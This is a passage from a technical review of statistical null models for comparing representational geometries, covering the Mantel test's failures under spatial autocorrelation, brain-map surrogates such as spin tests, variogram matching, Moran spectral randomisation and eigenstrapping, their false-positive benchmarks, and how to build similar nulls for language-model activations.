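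Rejecting the null also gives little information about which geometry two systems share. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, simulated brain responses to 92 images with a known structure and compared them with a range of candidate matrices. In a test across simulated subjects, all but one of the candidates were significantly related to the responses. The significant candidates included a category model that omitted the finer structure within each category.

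The permutation p-value applies only to the stimuli in the experiment. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) estimates how the result would vary with new stimuli by repeatedly drawing from the original set with replacement, leaving out comparisons between a stimulus and its own copy, and recomputing the result. For prompts that share templates, the researcher would have to draw whole templates rather than individual prompts.

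### How the Mantel test fails

Ecologists and geneticists use the Mantel test to check, for example, whether populations in similar environments are genetically similar. Their data are spatially autocorrelated. To see how this affects the test, *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2012) simulated pairs of independent random surfaces and sampled both at the same 50 sites. Since the surfaces were independent, every rejection was a false positive.

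Without spatial autocorrelation, the Mantel test gave false positives in 6% of 200 simulations. When autocorrelation extended so far that only sites on opposite sides of the map were roughly independent, the rate was 19%. With stronger autocorrelation, it was between 25% and 40%, depending on the version of the test, and it reached 55% with 200 sites. A more realistic simulation used the actual elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon and a made-up variable with the same autocorrelation as a parasitic infection there. Its false positive rate was 27.5%.

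Shuffling fails here because it destroys one surface's spatial structure. Two neighbouring sites tend to have similar values on both surfaces, so the distance between them is small in both matrices even though the surfaces are unrelated. Shuffling one surface pairs its small distances with arbitrary distances on the other. The surrogates therefore show how correlations vary when one surface has no spatial structure, and that range is too narrow. The partial Mantel test, which many researchers had hoped would solve this, first removes the linear effect of geographic distance from both matrices. That removed only a small part of the structure, and the 27.5% in the Cameroon simulation came from a partial test.

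Shared templates cause a similar failure in activations. Suppose two networks represent each of the 20 templates with a random vector, drawn independently for each network, and the template accounts for half the variance in each. About 5% of prompt pairs share a template, and these pairs are closer together in both networks. If the effective dimension is 50, the matrices of squared distances will have a correlation of about 0.23, which an ordinary shuffle would almost never produce. This correlation arises only because both networks separate the templates. Reordering whole templates preserves it in every surrogate, so the test rejects only if the same templates are also similar to each other in both networks. Tests that shuffle the pairing of samples between two models can have the same problem.

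### Replies and repairs

Legendre, Fortin and Borcard (2015) replied in *Should the Mantel test be used in spatial analysis?* that the test's null hypothesis is about two dissimilarity matrices, not the independence of the underlying variables. They recommended using the test only for questions about dissimilarities. Guillot and Rousset had already objected to an earlier version of this advice, arguing that researchers usually compute distances from values at individual sites and that any hypothesis is really about how those values are distributed. A claim that two systems share a geometry is about distances, so it meets the recommendation, but meeting it does not make prompts from the same template exchangeable.

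Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023) partly defended the test in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*. In their simulations, the false positive rate stayed at or below 5% when only one of the two variables was autocorrelated, but rose above 5% when both were. Guillot and Rousset had already described much the same condition for the test to be valid. It is unlikely to be met when both matrices come from activations for the same grouped prompts, because the grouping is likely to make both autocorrelated.

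Quilodrán and colleagues also found that converting values into distances weakens correlations and hides their sign. When two variables had a correlation of 0.5 across 100 samples, their distance matrices had an average correlation of only 0.17. A correlation of −0.5 also gave 0.17, so the test could not distinguish positive from negative relationships. With 25 samples, it detected the relationship less than half the time. When they imposed the correlation directly on the distances, the test detected it every time with 25 samples.

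The weakness of partial tests matters for language models too. Picozzi compared models by correlating matrices of distances between their next-word predictions, and found that at least 98% of the agreement remained after adjusting for similarity in spelling or for a predictor based on short word sequences. This is good evidence against a linear effect of these variables on the distances, but the adjustment could miss a nonlinear one. In the same study, a similar adjustment for surface features lowered the correlation between the models' shared geometry and a separate measure of sentence meaning from 0.44 to 0.23 on prompts that asked for facts.

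For maps on a regular grid, Guillot and Rousset suggested sliding one whole map across the other, a two-dimensional version of the circular shift. For points along a chain, *Inferential Structure Determination of Chromosomes from Single-Cell Hi-C Data* describes shuffling distances only among pairs with the same separation along the chain. The surrogates therefore keep the tendency of points near each other on the chain to be close together. Tokens in a text have a similar order. But because this method moves distances individually, it breaks the dependence between distances that involve the same point.

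Crabot, Clappe and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially-constrained permutation procedure*, generated surrogate maps with the same autocorrelation as the original, using a method that works for irregularly spaced sites. They confirmed that the ordinary test gives too many false positives. In their simulations the problem shrank as the number of samples grew, whereas Guillot and Rousset had found that it got worse. The results probably differ because Guillot and Rousset added sites to a surface whose smoothness stayed fixed, which is like adding prompts built from the same 20 templates. Crabot and colleagues defined autocorrelation between neighbouring sites, so adding sites also added nearly independent regions.

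Their surrogates brought the false positive rate back to about 5% and detected real relationships about as often as the ordinary test. This depended on correctly specifying which sites count as neighbours. With the wrong specification, the false positive rate was 11.5%. It fell to 4.9% when the team used a procedure that chose the specification from the data.

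## How do brain mapping and spatial statistics build nulls that keep spatial structure?

The Mantel test failed on spatial data because shuffling makes a smooth map rough. Ecologists and brain imaging researchers have since developed surrogate maps that are about as smooth as the original but have high and low regions in different places.

Neighbouring places on a smooth map are not independent observations, so two unrelated smooth maps often correlate strongly. Viladomat, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Significance of Global and Local Correlations under Spatial Autocorrelation*, give the extreme case of two straight lines with randomly chosen slopes, whose correlation is always 1 or −1 however many points a researcher samples. They also compare an index of species richness with the travel time to the nearest city at 19,926 locations in the tropical forests of the Americas.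 The correlation was 0.224, which would be more than 31 standard deviations from zero if the locations were independent. Against surrogates as smooth as the species map, the p-value was 0.057.

### Moran's I and the variogram

Two measures of spatial autocorrelation recur in this work. Moran's I summarises it in one number. Give each place i a standardised value zᵢ (mean 0, variance 1) and each pair of places a weight wᵢⱼ that is larger when they are closer together. Then

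I = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ / Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ.

Moran's I is positive when nearby places have similar values, close to zero when there is no spatial pattern, and negative when neighbours tend to have opposite values. Each pair of places is often weighted by one divided by the distance between them.

Suppose a map has six places around a ring, with the values 5, 4, 2, −5, −4 and −2 in order. Adjacent places have a weight of 1, and all other pairs have a weight of 0. The mean is zero and the variance is 90/6 = 15. The products of adjacent values are 20, 8, −10, 20, 8 and −10, which average 6, so Moran's I is 6/15 = 0.4. Random rearrangements of the values have an average I of −0.2.

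The variogram shows how similarity changes with distance:

γ(h) = half the average of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of places a distance h apart.

On the ring, γ is 9 for adjacent places, 21 for places two steps apart and 30 for places on opposite sides. The curve rises because nearby values differ less than distant ones. Shuffling flattens the curve, and γ averages 18 at every distance across the rearranged maps. Real data rarely have many pairs at exactly the same distance, so researchers group pairs into distance bands or smooth the curve.

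### Correcting the sample size

With N independent places, the correlation r between two unrelated maps has a variance of about 1/N. Richardson (1989), in *Processus spatialement dépendants*, gives the variance for two independent autocorrelated maps on a large regular grid:

var(r) ≈ (1/N) × Σᵥ ρ_X(v) ρ_Y(v).

Here v runs over every step between grid points, including zero, and ρ_X(v) is the correlation between values of map X that are a step v apart. If either map has no autocorrelation, only the zero step contributes, so the sum is 1 and the variance is the usual 1/N. Autocorrelation therefore widens the distribution only when both maps have it, which fits what Quilodrán and colleagues found for the Mantel test.

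Suppose 1,000 places lie along a line, and in both maps the correlation between places k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ. The sum is then (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5, so chance correlations between the maps have a standard deviation of 0.098 instead of 0.032.

In 1989 Peter Clifford, Sylvia Richardson and Denis Hémon built a test on this idea. They group pairs of places by distance, estimate each map's autocorrelation in each group and combine the estimates into a variance σ² for r. The effective sample size is

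M = 1 + 1/σ²,

and the researcher runs the ordinary significance test for a correlation as if there were M observations. For the 1,000 places on a line, M is about 106. The species map's p-value of 0.057 implies an M of only about 73, if chance correlations follow a bell curve. Pierre Dutilleul refined the variance formula in 1993 to allow for the estimation of each map's mean, which matters most in small samples.

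The effective sample size is closely related to the effective dimension of a set of activations. A correlation is the cosine between two centred maps, and when the maps have the same covariance, 1/σ² is approximately the participation ratio of that covariance.

Like the circular shift, the correction assumes stationarity. It also assumes that the maps are Gaussian, and Viladomat and colleagues object that smooth real-world data tend not to be. ESSE, a software package for brain maps, includes a version that does not require stationarity. But an effective sample size helps only with correlation coefficients and closely related statistics. Surrogate maps can provide a null distribution for any statistic, and four ways to make them are described below.

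### The spin test

Aaron Alexander-Bloch and colleagues introduced the spin test for maps of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, in 2018. Imaging software represents the cortex as a mesh of thousands of points (vertices) and can inflate each hemisphere into a sphere. Markello, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *neuromaps*, describe the procedure:

1. Place the map's values on the spherical version of the mesh.
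2. Rotate the sphere by a random angle, by multiplying the coordinates of all the vertices by a random rotation matrix.
3. Give each original vertex the value of the nearest rotated vertex.
4. Apply the mirror image of the rotation to the other hemisphere.
5. Correlate the rotated map with the second map, which stays in place, and repeat about 1,000 times.

This extends the circular shift for tokens in a text to a sphere. On the six-place ring, it would move all the values by the same number of places, between one and five.

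The neuromaps tutorial *Spatial nulls for significance testing* compares a map of brain activity across cognitive tasks with a map of gene expression. Their correlation over 20,484 vertices is 0.339, which would be about 48 standard deviations from zero if the vertices were independent, but the spin test gives p = 0.178.

Scanning more people would not remove this uncertainty. *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* (2026) shows that as the number of participants grows, noise averages out of both maps and each rotation's correlation settles at a value that depends only on the underlying spatial patterns, but these values still vary across rotations. Adding names to a fixed set of prompt templates does not help for much the same reason.

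The spin test preserves nearly all the values, the distances between them on the sphere, and the details of the pattern, including sharp edges and clusters. It randomizes only the pattern's position on the brain. The p-value is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, every rotation of the map is as likely as the original. The map must therefore be about equally smooth everywhere on the sphere and in every direction.

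Spin tests project the folded cortex onto a sphere, which stretches some distances and shrinks others. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, measured how much rotation changed Moran's I in simulated maps. The average change was 0.0007 for maps generated directly on a sphere and 0.03 for maps generated on the folded cortex. Rotation preserves distances on the sphere, so the larger change comes from the projection.

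A different problem comes from the medial wall, an area on the inner face of each hemisphere that has no cortex and so no data. A rotation moves this gap onto real cortex and moves some real data into the medial wall. The original method leaves out the affected vertices, so each surrogate covers only part of the cortex.

Many researchers average their maps over a few dozen or a few hundred regions, called parcels, before testing them. Parcels differ in size and shape, so a rotated parcel rarely lands exactly on another. *Spatial null models*, a software guide by Ross Markello and Bratislav Misic, describes five ways to reassign the values. Four are named after the first authors of the studies that introduced them, and the fifth, the Hungarian variant, after an assignment algorithm.

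| Variant | Value each parcel receives | Effect on the set of values | Medial wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vázquez-Rodríguez | That of the parcel whose rotated centre is nearest | Some values repeat and others disappear | Filled from the nearest parcel |
| Baum | The most common value among the vertices that land in it | Some values repeat | Parcel dropped if the wall covers it completely |
| Cornblath | The average of the vertices that land in it | Values change slightly | Parcel dropped if the wall covers it completely |
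| Váša | A different parcel's value each time, matching the most distant pairs first | Exact rearrangement | Ignored |
| Hungarian | A different parcel's value each time, with the smallest total distance between matched parcels | Exact rearrangement | Ignored |

An exact rearrangement of the parcel values makes the map less smooth. If a parcel's natural match has rotated into the medial wall, its value may have to come from further away.

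The spin test needs a spherical surface, so it can't be used for structures deep in the brain. *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* (2026) therefore uses it only for the cortex, and uses Moran spectral randomisation for the cerebellum, the brainstem and other structures below the cortex.

### Variogram matching

Viladomat and colleagues devised variogram matching for their species map, and Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, adapted it to the brain in a software package named BrainSMASH. The method shuffles a map completely and then restores its smoothness:

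1. Compute the variogram γ of the real map.
2. Shuffle the values across all places.
3. Smooth the shuffled map by replacing each value with a weighted average over the k nearest places, with weights that decline exponentially with distance. Call the result x_k and its variogram γ_k.
4. Use linear regression to find the numbers α and β that bring βγ_k + α closest to γ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several values of k, and keep the one with the best fit.
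6. Compute the surrogate √|β| x_k + √|α| z, where z is random noise with variance 1.

The last step works because multiplying a map by a constant multiplies its variogram by the constant's square, and the variograms of independent maps add. Noise with variance 1 has a flat variogram at 1, so when α and β are both positive, the surrogate's expected variogram is βγ_k + α, the curve that the regression fitted to the real map's variogram. When α is negative, the absolute value allows the noise term to be computed, but the surrogate is rougher than the real map.

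Variogram matching roughly preserves how similarity falls off with distance. Burt and colleagues fit only the shortest quarter of all distances, reasoning that autocorrelation is mainly local, so the surrogates may not match the real map over longer distances. The method destroys the map's position, its edges and any other arrangement that the variogram does not capture. It also changes the original values, but a researcher can restore them by replacing each surrogate value with the real value of the same rank.

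The method needs no formula for the variogram, but it assumes stationarity and uses a single curve to describe the whole map in all directions. If a map is patchy at the front of the brain and smooth at the back, its surrogates will have an intermediate smoothness throughout. If a map varies more slowly from front to back than from top to bottom, its surrogates will vary at an intermediate rate in both directions.

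Variogram matching works wherever a researcher can measure distances between places. The BrainSMASH software uses distance along the surface for the cortex and straight-line distance for structures beneath it, according to the *Approach* section of its documentation. Computing all the distances takes a lot of computation for detailed maps, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of places. For these maps, the software keeps only each place's nearest neighbours (1,000 of them in the cortical analyses by Burt and colleagues) and estimates the variogram from a random sample of places.

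Burt and colleagues also show why a full surrogate map is more useful than a corrected p-value. A common analysis ranks 16,088 genes by how closely their expression follows a brain map, selects the top 1,000 and checks which biological functions are over-represented among them. No simple formula gives the chance distribution of the final list. They ran surrogate maps through the entire analysis and found that spatial autocorrelation alone could make functions appear significant.

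### Moran spectral randomisation

Wagner and Dray (2015), in *Generating spatially constrained null models for irregularly spaced data*, build surrogates from a set of basic spatial patterns. Crabot and colleagues used this method to repair the Mantel test. It has four steps:

1. Build a matrix of weights between places, for instance from inverse distances, and centre its rows and columns.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of the matrix. Each one is a spatial pattern, and its eigenvalue is proportional to its Moran's I, so the patterns range from broad gradients to rapid alternation.
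3. Write the map as a weighted sum of these patterns.
4. Change the signs of the weights at random, and add the patterns up again.

The six-place ring has five such patterns, and its map needs only three of them. Scaled to whole numbers, they are

- A = (2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1), with I = 0.5
- B = (0, 1, 1, 0, −1, −1), with I = 0.5
- C = (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), with I = −1.

A and B are single waves around the ring, a quarter of a wavelength apart, while C alternates from place to place. The map (5, 4, 2, −5, −4, −2) equals 2A + 3B + C. Flipping the sign of C gives the surrogate 2A + 3B − C = (3, 6, 0, −3, −6, 0). The products of its adjacent values are 18, 0, 0, 18, 0 and 0, which still average 6, and its variance is still 15, so Moran's I remains 0.4. The variogram also remains 9, 21 and 30, although the map's values have changed.

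With three patterns, there are only eight combinations of signs. These include the original map and its negative, and half of the eight correlate with the original at 0.87 or more in absolute value. In *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) object to sign flips on real brain maps because a few patterns often account for most of a smooth map. Many surrogates therefore closely resemble the original or its negative, and the null distribution has several separate peaks.

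Another version of the method works on pairs of patterns instead of flipping signs. Dray's software manual, *Moran spectral randomization*, includes this procedure, and LCBC's *null_moran*, a function for brain maps, uses it by default and describes it as a random rotation of two patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues. On the ring, A and B form such a pair. The rotation can divide their combined variance between them in any proportion, so the number of possible surrogates is unlimited. If all of the variance goes to A, the surrogate is about (6.3, 1.6, −1.6, −6.3, −1.6, 1.6), which also has an I of 0.4. In most real maps, the two patterns in a pair have slightly different values of Moran's I, so the rotation preserves I only approximately, whereas sign flips preserve it exactly.

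Both versions scramble the positions of the map's features and how its patterns line up with each other. They can randomise several variables together while keeping the correlations between them, which is useful for any data with many values at each location. The method works on irregularly spaced sites, on surfaces and in volumes, and needs little tuning beyond choosing the weights.

The main assumption is again stationarity. Wagner and Dray found that the test was accurate for stationary data, even with very small and irregular samples, but was sensitive to linear trends. If two variables both change steadily from west to east, they will correlate whether or not anything else connects them, and the test can return a p-value that is too small. A tutorial from NESCent (2016), an evolutionary biology centre, gives an example. In a simulated population of 500 individuals, the test linked a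 genetic variant that had no effect on survival to a fake environmental variable, which was each individual's east–west coordinate. This variant had already been singled out from 100 for its unusual spatial pattern, so the example does not show how common the problem is.

### Eigenstrapping

Koussis and colleagues take their basic patterns from the shape of the brain instead of a table of weights. A surface has natural patterns of vibration, much as a drum does, and these geometric eigenmodes are the solutions ψ of

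Δψ = −λψ,

where Δ is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which measures how a value on a curved surface differs from the values around it. A small λ means a long wavelength. On a perfect sphere the eigenmodes come in groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on, and all the modes in a group have the same λ. Folding the surface makes the values within a group slightly unequal but leaves the groups recognisable. The method, which they call eigenstrapping, then has four steps:

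1. Write the map as a weighted sum of eigenmodes, plus a residual for any detail too fine for the modes included.
2. Sort the modes into the groups they would form on a sphere.
3. In each group, divide every mode by √λ to put the modes on an equal footing, mix them with a random rotation matrix, and multiply by √λ again. Each group gets its own rotation.
4. Add up the rotated modes using the original weights. The residual can be shuffled and added back, or left out.

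The third step extends the rotation of A and B on the ring to groups of any size. It moves variation between patterns of similar wavelength but keeps the total at each wavelength about the same. The surrogates therefore match the real map's autocorrelation at both short and long distances. Adding many independently rotated patterns brings the distribution of values closer to a bell curve, so the software can optionally restore the original distribution.

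Eigenstrapping destroys any structure that depends on how different wavelengths line up. Koussis and colleagues projected a picture of a human face onto the cortex. The spin test moved and distorted the face but left its texture largely intact, while eigenstrapping produced surrogates with a similar variogram but no recognisable face. They argue that this loss is harmless for an ordinary correlation between two maps, because the correlation does not depend on such structure. But a statistic that responds to edges or clusters could be higher for the real map than for the eigenstrapped surrogates simply because the real map has sharp borders, and a researcher would need the spin test to rule that out.

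The method requires a mesh but not a sphere. It can leave out the medial wall by treating its border as an edge of the surface. Koussis and colleagues also applied it to three structures beneath the cortex, the thalamus, hippocampus and striatum. It makes no assumption about the form of the variogram, but it assumes that the modes in a group have similar wavelengths and that smoothness does not differ too sharply between regions. The researcher has to choose how many modes to include. Koussis and colleagues used 6,000 for a detailed map with 32,492 vertices. For simulated maps, they used from 2,500 for pure noise to as few as three for the smoothest.

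The choice of method can change whether two maps appear significantly related. Koussis and colleagues tested a map of cognitive activity against a map of gene expression, a pair much like the one in the neuromaps tutorial. The p-value was 0.008 with variogram matching, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenstrapping. Three other brain maps were significantly related to gene expression under all three methods. Variogram matching gave the narrowest null distribution in every comparison, and its surrogates looked noisier than the real map, probably because they had lost some of the real map's long-range smoothness. That is a reason to distrust the 0.008, but nobody knows whether those two maps are truly related, so checking the p-values requires simulated maps that are unrelated by construction.

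## How often do spatial nulls still produce false positives?

A researcher can measure a test's false positive rate by running it on maps that are unrelated by construction:

1. Generate two random maps independently of each other, with a chosen smoothness.
2. Make surrogates of one map, correlate them with the other map, and compute the p-value.
3. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of pairs, and count how often p falls below 0.05.
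4. Do the same for rougher and smoother maps.

A sound test rejects the null hypothesis for about 5% of the pairs at every level of smoothness. Because of chance, even a test with a true rate of exactly 5% would reject between 3.1% and 6.9% of pairs in 95% of benchmarks with 500 pairs, and between 3.6% and 6.4% with 1,000 pairs. A stricter check is whether all the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

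### Ten null models compared

In 2021 Ross Markello and Bratislav Misic compared ten published methods, which their guide *Spatial null models* describes. Two ignore spatial structure: the textbook significance test for a correlation, and a plain shuffle of the map's values. Five are the variants of the spin test for parcels. The other three are variogram matching, Moran spectral randomisation and an older method from Burt's group, which models a map y as

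y = ρWy + u,

where W contains weights that depend on the distance between regions, ρ sets how strongly regions resemble each other, and u is random noise. The researcher fits W and ρ to the real map, then draws new noise and solves for y to get a surrogate.

A companion page, *Simulated data analyses*, explains how Markello and Misic made their test maps. They generated three-dimensional random fields with adjustable smoothness and projected them onto the cortex. They wanted pairs of maps with a correlation of 0.15. Drawing maps at random until two correlated that strongly would have been easy for smooth maps but nearly impossible for rough ones, so they started from random vectors that were already correlated and discarded any pair that missed the target after smoothing.

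*Connectome-based biophysical models of pathological protein spreading in neurodegenerative diseases* summarises the comparison as showing that nulls that preserve spatial autocorrelation gave more accurate results than those that ignore it. But Koussis and colleagues cite the same comparison as showing that both the spin test and variogram matching had false positive rates of 10 to 50% on very smooth maps, which is 2 to 10 times too high. They add that Moran spectral randomisation also controlled false positives less well in similar tests. *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex* describes the spin test as the most effective option for very smooth maps.

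Plain shuffling produces many more false positives than spatial nulls. NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a July 2026 benchmark that follows Markello and Misic's method, reports that shuffling has a false positive rate of 60 to 70% for maps about as smooth as real ones. The rate is high because a brain map that smooth has only about 10 effective degrees of freedom, whether it is divided into 70 regions or 400. With 200 regions, shuffling sets the 5% threshold at a correlation of about 0.14. But if two maps contain only as much information as 12 independent observations, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.30, and nearly two-thirds of unrelated pairs will exceed the threshold. With 400 regions, the threshold falls to about 0.10 while the standard deviation stays the same, so about three-quarters will exceed it.

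### Results for the newer methods

Koussis and colleagues tested eigenstrapping, the spin test and variogram matching on 1,000 pairs of maps at each of seven levels of smoothness. NiSpace tested Moran spectral randomisation on 500 pairs at each of four levels, varying the number of spatial patterns used to build the surrogates. Both describe smoothness with α, which is 0 for maps with no autocorrelation and 3 for very smooth ones. The table shows the false positive rates. The Moran results are for a cortex divided into 200 regions and the others are for a mesh of 10,242 points, so small differences between the Moran results and the others mean little.

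| Null model | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenstrapping | 5.3% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Spin test | 5.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Moran, 15 patterns | 7.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| Moran, 100 patterns | 6.8% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 15.2% |

Variogram matching had the highest false positive rates, at 29.2% for α = 2 and 36.3% for α = 3. This makes it harder to trust the p-value of 0.008 that the method gave for the maps of cognitive activity and gene expression.

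Eigenstrapping did best, but Koussis and colleagues developed it. They chose the number of eigenmodes for each level of smoothness using a rule based on the measured smoothness of the simulated pairs. Someone with a real map has to make the same choice, and the benchmark doesn't show what happens if they choose badly.

The Moran results suggest that the number of patterns could matter a lot. At α = 2, increasing it from 15 to 100 more than doubled the false positive rate. At α = 1, 15 patterns gave a rate of only 1.6%, which means the test was too strict and would miss some real relationships, while 50 patterns gave 3.8%. No single number worked at every level of α. NiSpace's developers chose 15 as its default partly because of benchmarks like this one, so new simulations would test that default more fairly.

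At α = 3, even 15 patterns gave too many false positives. NiSpace attributes this to sign flips producing few distinct surrogates when a few patterns dominate a smooth map. Deriving the patterns from each map's own variogram should spread the map over more of them, but the false positive rate was still 10.0% with 15 patterns and 18.4% with 100.

Most real brain maps, but not all, are rougher than the maps simulated at α = 3. The simulated maps had an average Moran's I of 0.10 at α = 2 and 0.14 at α = 3. In one collection of 11,146 gene expression maps, the average was 0.13.

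A test with a correct false positive rate can still miss real correlations. Koussis and colleagues also simulated pairs of maps with true correlations between 0.1 and 0.9. Eigenstrapping detected nearly all of them when the maps were rough, but missed many of the weaker ones when the maps were very smooth. Any valid test would have trouble detecting these, because unrelated smooth maps often have correlations just as large.

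### Why the spin test fails on a folded cortex

Bazinet and colleagues traced the spin test's extra false positives to maps generated on the folded cortex. They generated 1,000 random maps at each of six levels of smoothness and used the spin test to compare every map with the other 999. They did this once with maps generated directly on a sphere and once with maps generated on the folded cortex. On the sphere, the average false positive rate was 5% at every level. On the cortex, it rose as the maps became smoother.

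The error therefore comes from projecting the cortex onto a sphere and back, which changes the distances between points, rather than from the rotation. Better software could reduce the distortion but not remove it, since no projection between two surfaces that curve differently can preserve every distance.

Maps that lost more autocorrelation under rotation also tended to have more false positives (correlation of 0.76). Moran's I changed by only 0.03 on average, so even a null that preserves structure quite closely can exaggerate significance, and researchers need simulations to find out by how much.

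The error also differs from map to map. Bazinet and colleagues compared 28 real brain maps with their own rotated versions. A real map's Moran's I ranged from 2.17 standard deviations above the average for its rotated versions (a map of how much brain connectivity varies between people) to 1.63 below it (a map of cerebral blood volume). If the pattern in the simulations holds for real maps, the spin test is too lenient for the connectivity map and too strict for the blood volume map.

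One remedy is to discard the rotations that distort distances most. Bazinet and colleagues generated 10,000 rotations and scored each by the correlation between the distances before and after the whole procedure. Discarding the worst 77.5%, which left only rotations scoring above about 0.64, reduced the false positive rate to 5%.

This reduces statistical power, because the rotations that distort distances least tend to move the map only slightly, so the surrogates resemble the original. When the team discarded even more rotations, the false positive rate fell below 5%. They warn that the 77.5% cutoff may not suit other data. Researchers who use this remedy should set the cutoff before seeing the result, since changing it can change the p-value.

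### Testing a null on realistic data

Random fields of this kind are about equally smooth everywhere, but real brain maps often aren't. Koussis and colleagues therefore joined the front half of a smooth map to the back half of a rougher one. The false positive rate for eigenstrapping stayed near 5% until α differed by more than 0.7 between the halves, then rose.

Real scans can also supply the null data. In *Network enrichment significance testing in brain–phenotype association studies*, Weinstein, Vandekar and colleagues (2024) asked whether the effects of age and sex on the brain are stronger inside particular networks than outside them. To create data with no effect, they shuffled age or sex among roughly a thousand participants, then drew samples of 50 to 300 people. The resulting maps have no true association with age or sex, but they keep the smoothness of real scans, including its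 variation across the brain.

Weinstein and colleagues argue that the spin test doesn't suit their question. It tests whether a map lines up with a network better than rotated maps do, and a map could pass because it is smoother inside the network, even if the effects there are no stronger. Their own test shuffles the participants and recalculates the map each time, so it doesn't rely on assumptions about how smoothness varies across the brain. However, it requires data from individual participants, whereas a spin test needs only the finished map.

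### Gene sets: randomise the map or the genes?

The same mismatch between null and question arises when researchers compare a brain map with a set of genes. Suppose a map shows where the cortex is thinner in people with a psychiatric disorder, and a researcher suspects that genes involved in synapses play a part. The researcher correlates the map with the expression map of each gene in the set and averages the correlations. There are two common ways to test the average:

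- Rotate the brain map and keep the genes. Geneticists call this a self-contained null. Rejecting it means that the genes follow this map more closely than they follow rotated versions of it.
- Keep the brain map and draw random sets of the same number of genes. This is a competitive null. Rejecting it means that these genes follow the map more closely than other genes do.

Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes*, tested both nulls on 1,000 simulated maps and 500 gene sets, each containing 20 to 200 genes drawn at random from 6,513. Both nulls could produce false positives, even though neither the maps nor the gene sets had any biological meaning.

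Random gene sets fail when the genes in the real set are co-expressed, meaning they tend to be active in the same places. Ben Fulcher and colleagues had already identified this problem. If one co-expressed gene happens to correlate with a map, the others probably will too, so the average correlation varies much more than for unrelated genes. The design effect can be calculated as it was for the prompt templates. For 100 genes with an average pairwise correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, which makes the standard deviation of the average about 4.6 times larger than for uncorrelated genes. If the randomly drawn genes are uncorrelated, about two-thirds of unrelated maps would appear significant.

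Rotating the map avoids this because the gene set, and therefore its co-expression, stays the same in every surrogate. Cao and colleagues found that each gene set was significantly related to about 5% of the simulated maps, which is the expected false-positive rate. But when they used the average absolute correlation as the statistic, these false positives were concentrated in a few maps. Seventy-two of the 1,000 maps were significantly related to more than 80% of the gene sets, and 13 were related to all 500.

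Those 72 maps tended to have strong positive correlations with many genes and strong negative correlations with many others, so almost any set of genes had a large average absolute correlation with them. They make up 7.2% of all the maps, not far above the 5% that the test allows, so the rotation null roughly controls the false positive rate when averaged over maps. But a researcher usually has only one map, and if it is one of the 72, nearly every gene set will look important. The researcher then can't learn anything specific about synapses from the result for synapse genes.

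Cao and colleagues recommend the plain average for rotated maps, because positive and negative correlations then cancel. For random gene sets they recommend statistics that ignore the sign, such as the average absolute correlation, which were much less sensitive to co-expression. Drawing random sets whose co-expression matches that of the real set also reduced the false positives. Rotating the map and randomising the genes at the same time did not help. This combined null was as sensitive to co-expression as random gene sets were, and a few maps still appeared related to most gene sets.

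## How can structure-preserving nulls be built for activation vectors?

A null for a brain map has to keep the map's smoothness. Activations have three kinds of structure that play a similar role: their coordinates covary, samples that share a template or document resemble one another, and neighbouring tokens in a text tend to have similar activations.

Order within a text is the closest match to position on the cortex, because tokens have distances between them and the coordinates of an activation vector do not. Coordinate 17 is no nearer to coordinate 18 than to coordinate 900, and renumbering all the coordinates, together with the weights that read and write them, would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Cortical null models that rotate a sphere or match a variogram therefore can't be applied across coordinates.

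Researchers can record millions of activations from a language model and estimate their covariance directly, without the stationarity assumption needed to estimate how values covary in a single brain map. The estimate needs more activations than coordinates. With 500 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the estimated covariance is zero outside a 499-dimensional subspace, so every Gaussian surrogate will lie inside it.

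The covariance also has to come from the layer under test. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same permutation procedure at every layer of several models. The null distribution was wider at layers where the activations had lower effective dimension, with rank correlations between the two of −0.78 to −0.98. It widened with depth in some models and narrowed in another, GPT-OSS, so a threshold computed at one layer can be badly wrong at the next.

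For order within a text, phase randomisation is a more flexible alternative to the circular shift. It uses a Fourier transform to write a sequence as a sum of waves, then shifts each wave by a random amount while keeping its amplitude. *Efficient Coherence Inference Using the Demodulated Band Transform* (2025), a study of brain signals, describes the resulting surrogates as widely recommended because they keep the amplitude at each frequency and destroy the alignment between waves. With activations, the researcher should shift a given frequency by the same amount in every coordinate to preserve the covariance between coordinates. Randomising the activations is better than randomising the labels, since a label that takes only the values 0 and 1 would become continuous. Like the circular shift, the method assumes stationarity.

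### A ladder of nulls

Most claims about geometry concern directions or sets of concept vectors, and covariance matters most for these. The table lists nulls roughly in order of how much of the data's structure they preserve, from least to most.

| Null | What the surrogates keep | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic vectors | Length | Any direction would do as well |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian vectors | Mean and covariance of the activations | Any direction typical of the activations' covariance would do as well |
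| Vectors inside the leading principal components | The high-variance subspace | Any direction in that subspace would do as well |
| Averaged random differences | Covariance, and some outliers | Averaging differences between unrelated activations would do as well |
| Sign-randomised differences | The prompts, their pairing and the fitting procedure | It makes no difference which prompt in a pair has the concept |
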